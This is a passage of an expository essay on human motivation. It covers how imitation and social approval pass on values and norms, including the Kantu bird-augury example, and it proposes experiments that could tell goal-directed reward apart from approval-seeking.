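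In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) apply the idea to whole societies. People are more likely to imitate those who resemble them, have high status or are good at what they do. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that medieval French serfs copied other serfs more than nobles, because nobles seemed too different from them despite their status. People who now think of everyone as equal may be more willing to copy the rich, so a taste for wealth could spread to people who have never benefited from wealth. In their theory, imitation also preserves a society's values, while direct experience of reward and punishment changes them as social conditions change. The medieval example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, since nobody can measure what serfs wanted.

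### Approval and the spread of norms

Other people also teach by reacting. In *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, the philosopher Haggeo Cadenas argues that approval and disapproval work as reward and punishment, and so pass on norms, by which he means regular ways of behaving. He argues that evolution would favour learning this way because it is safer and quicker. A scolding teaches a child not to eat a poisonous mushroom without the risk of dying from it. A farmer whose crop fails next year can't tell whether to blame the seed, the soil or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can frown at a mistake during planting, within the second or so that learning in the striatum seems to require.

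Learners must be able to trust their teachers, and Cadenas argues that early humans often could. He draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's view that people hunted in groups as early as 1.8 million years ago. Everyone at a hunt could see who took too much, and parents gained from raising children whom other hunters would accept.

Norms can spread this way even when they do not work as people think. Among the Kantu of Kalimantan, farmers choose where to sow by observing birds. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks the practice helps by making the choice random, which protects farmers from faulty reasoning about floods. Cadenas adds that neighbours approve of those who consult the birds and disapprove of those who try something else, which could keep the practice going whatever its effect on the harvest. In a community that admires titles, the wish for them could persist in the same way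 even if they were of little use to anyone.

Cadenas proposes that approval is a learned reward rather than an innate one, and that infants come to value it through the way their parents' moods affect them. This learning could begin before birth, since a mother's emotional state affects the chemistry of the womb. Castro and Toro also think approval transmits culture, but they appear to attribute its power to a specialised adaptation. Cadenas presents his account as a possibility and reports no experiment that would decide between the two explanations.

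### Separating goals from approval

Rigoli doubts that instruction is a separate source of value. People may follow instructions to win approval, so that the instructed outcome is only a means. Repeated approval might turn that outcome into an end, but this would be conditioned reinforcement. Alternatively, the listener might learn from the instruction what the instructor wants and come to want it by imitation. According to Rigoli, no experiment has yet shown that telling people to pursue something makes them want it for itself.

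Molinaro and Collins's task could be adapted to test for this. After the last block, the experimenter could tell participants that the goal images no longer mean anything, then give them a key that only displays one of the images. If they pressed it more often for a former goal image that had appeared only once or twice than for an equally familiar image, the instruction would have given the goal image some value of its own. The experiment could also test the role of approval by having some participants choose their goals privately, knowing that nobody would see their results, while an experimenter praises the results of others. If approval supplies the reward, the private group should learn less well. Equal learning would be harder to interpret, because people can imagine an audience.

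A different test could show why the children wanted the discs. The children who watched their classmates could later see them lose interest in the discs. If the pleasure lay in matching the others, the discs should then lose their appeal almost at once, but if the children had come to want the discs themselves, the appeal should last longer. Using a child they dislike as the model would also help, since a wish to bond should then have little effect.

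The two explanations have different implications for someone who has just started to want a promotion. If meeting a goal is rewarding in itself, each step towards the promotion can reinforce the work immediately, even if the person has never been promoted. The desire should fade when they give up the goal, unless long practice has turned it into an automatic rule. If the reward comes from approval, the desire depends more on the people around them and should weaken if they move somewhere nobody cares about titles.
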